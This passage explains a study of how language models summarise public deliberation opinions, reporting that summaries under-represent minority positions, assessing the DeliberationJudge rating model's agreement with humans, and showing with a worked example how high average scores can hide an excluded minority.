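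The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They used it to test 18 language models as summarisers and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result. DeliberationJudge compared each summary only with opinions that the summarising model had been given, so minority comments missing from the input can't explain the under-representation.

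The size of the problem is less certain, because DeliberationJudge is an imperfect substitute for human raters. Its predictions correlated moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model tested. When the researchers used it to rank the five original summarising models, its ranking matched the human one less well on representation (0.60) than on neutrality (0.90) or informativeness (1.00). These three figures are rough because they are based on only five models.

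A summary can also have a high average score and still leave some people out. Suppose 270 of 300 participants share one view, the other 30 hold another, and each person has a score from 0 to 1 for how well a summary represents them.

| | Score from each of the 270 | Score from each of the 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary that nearly ignores the minority | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.82** |
| Summary that covers both views | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

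A developer who picks the summariser with the best average would choose the one that nearly ignores the 30. Generative social choice reduces this risk by writing separate statements for different groups. An organiser who wants a single summary can instead read the comments behind the lowest scores and add what is missing before anyone drafts a rule.
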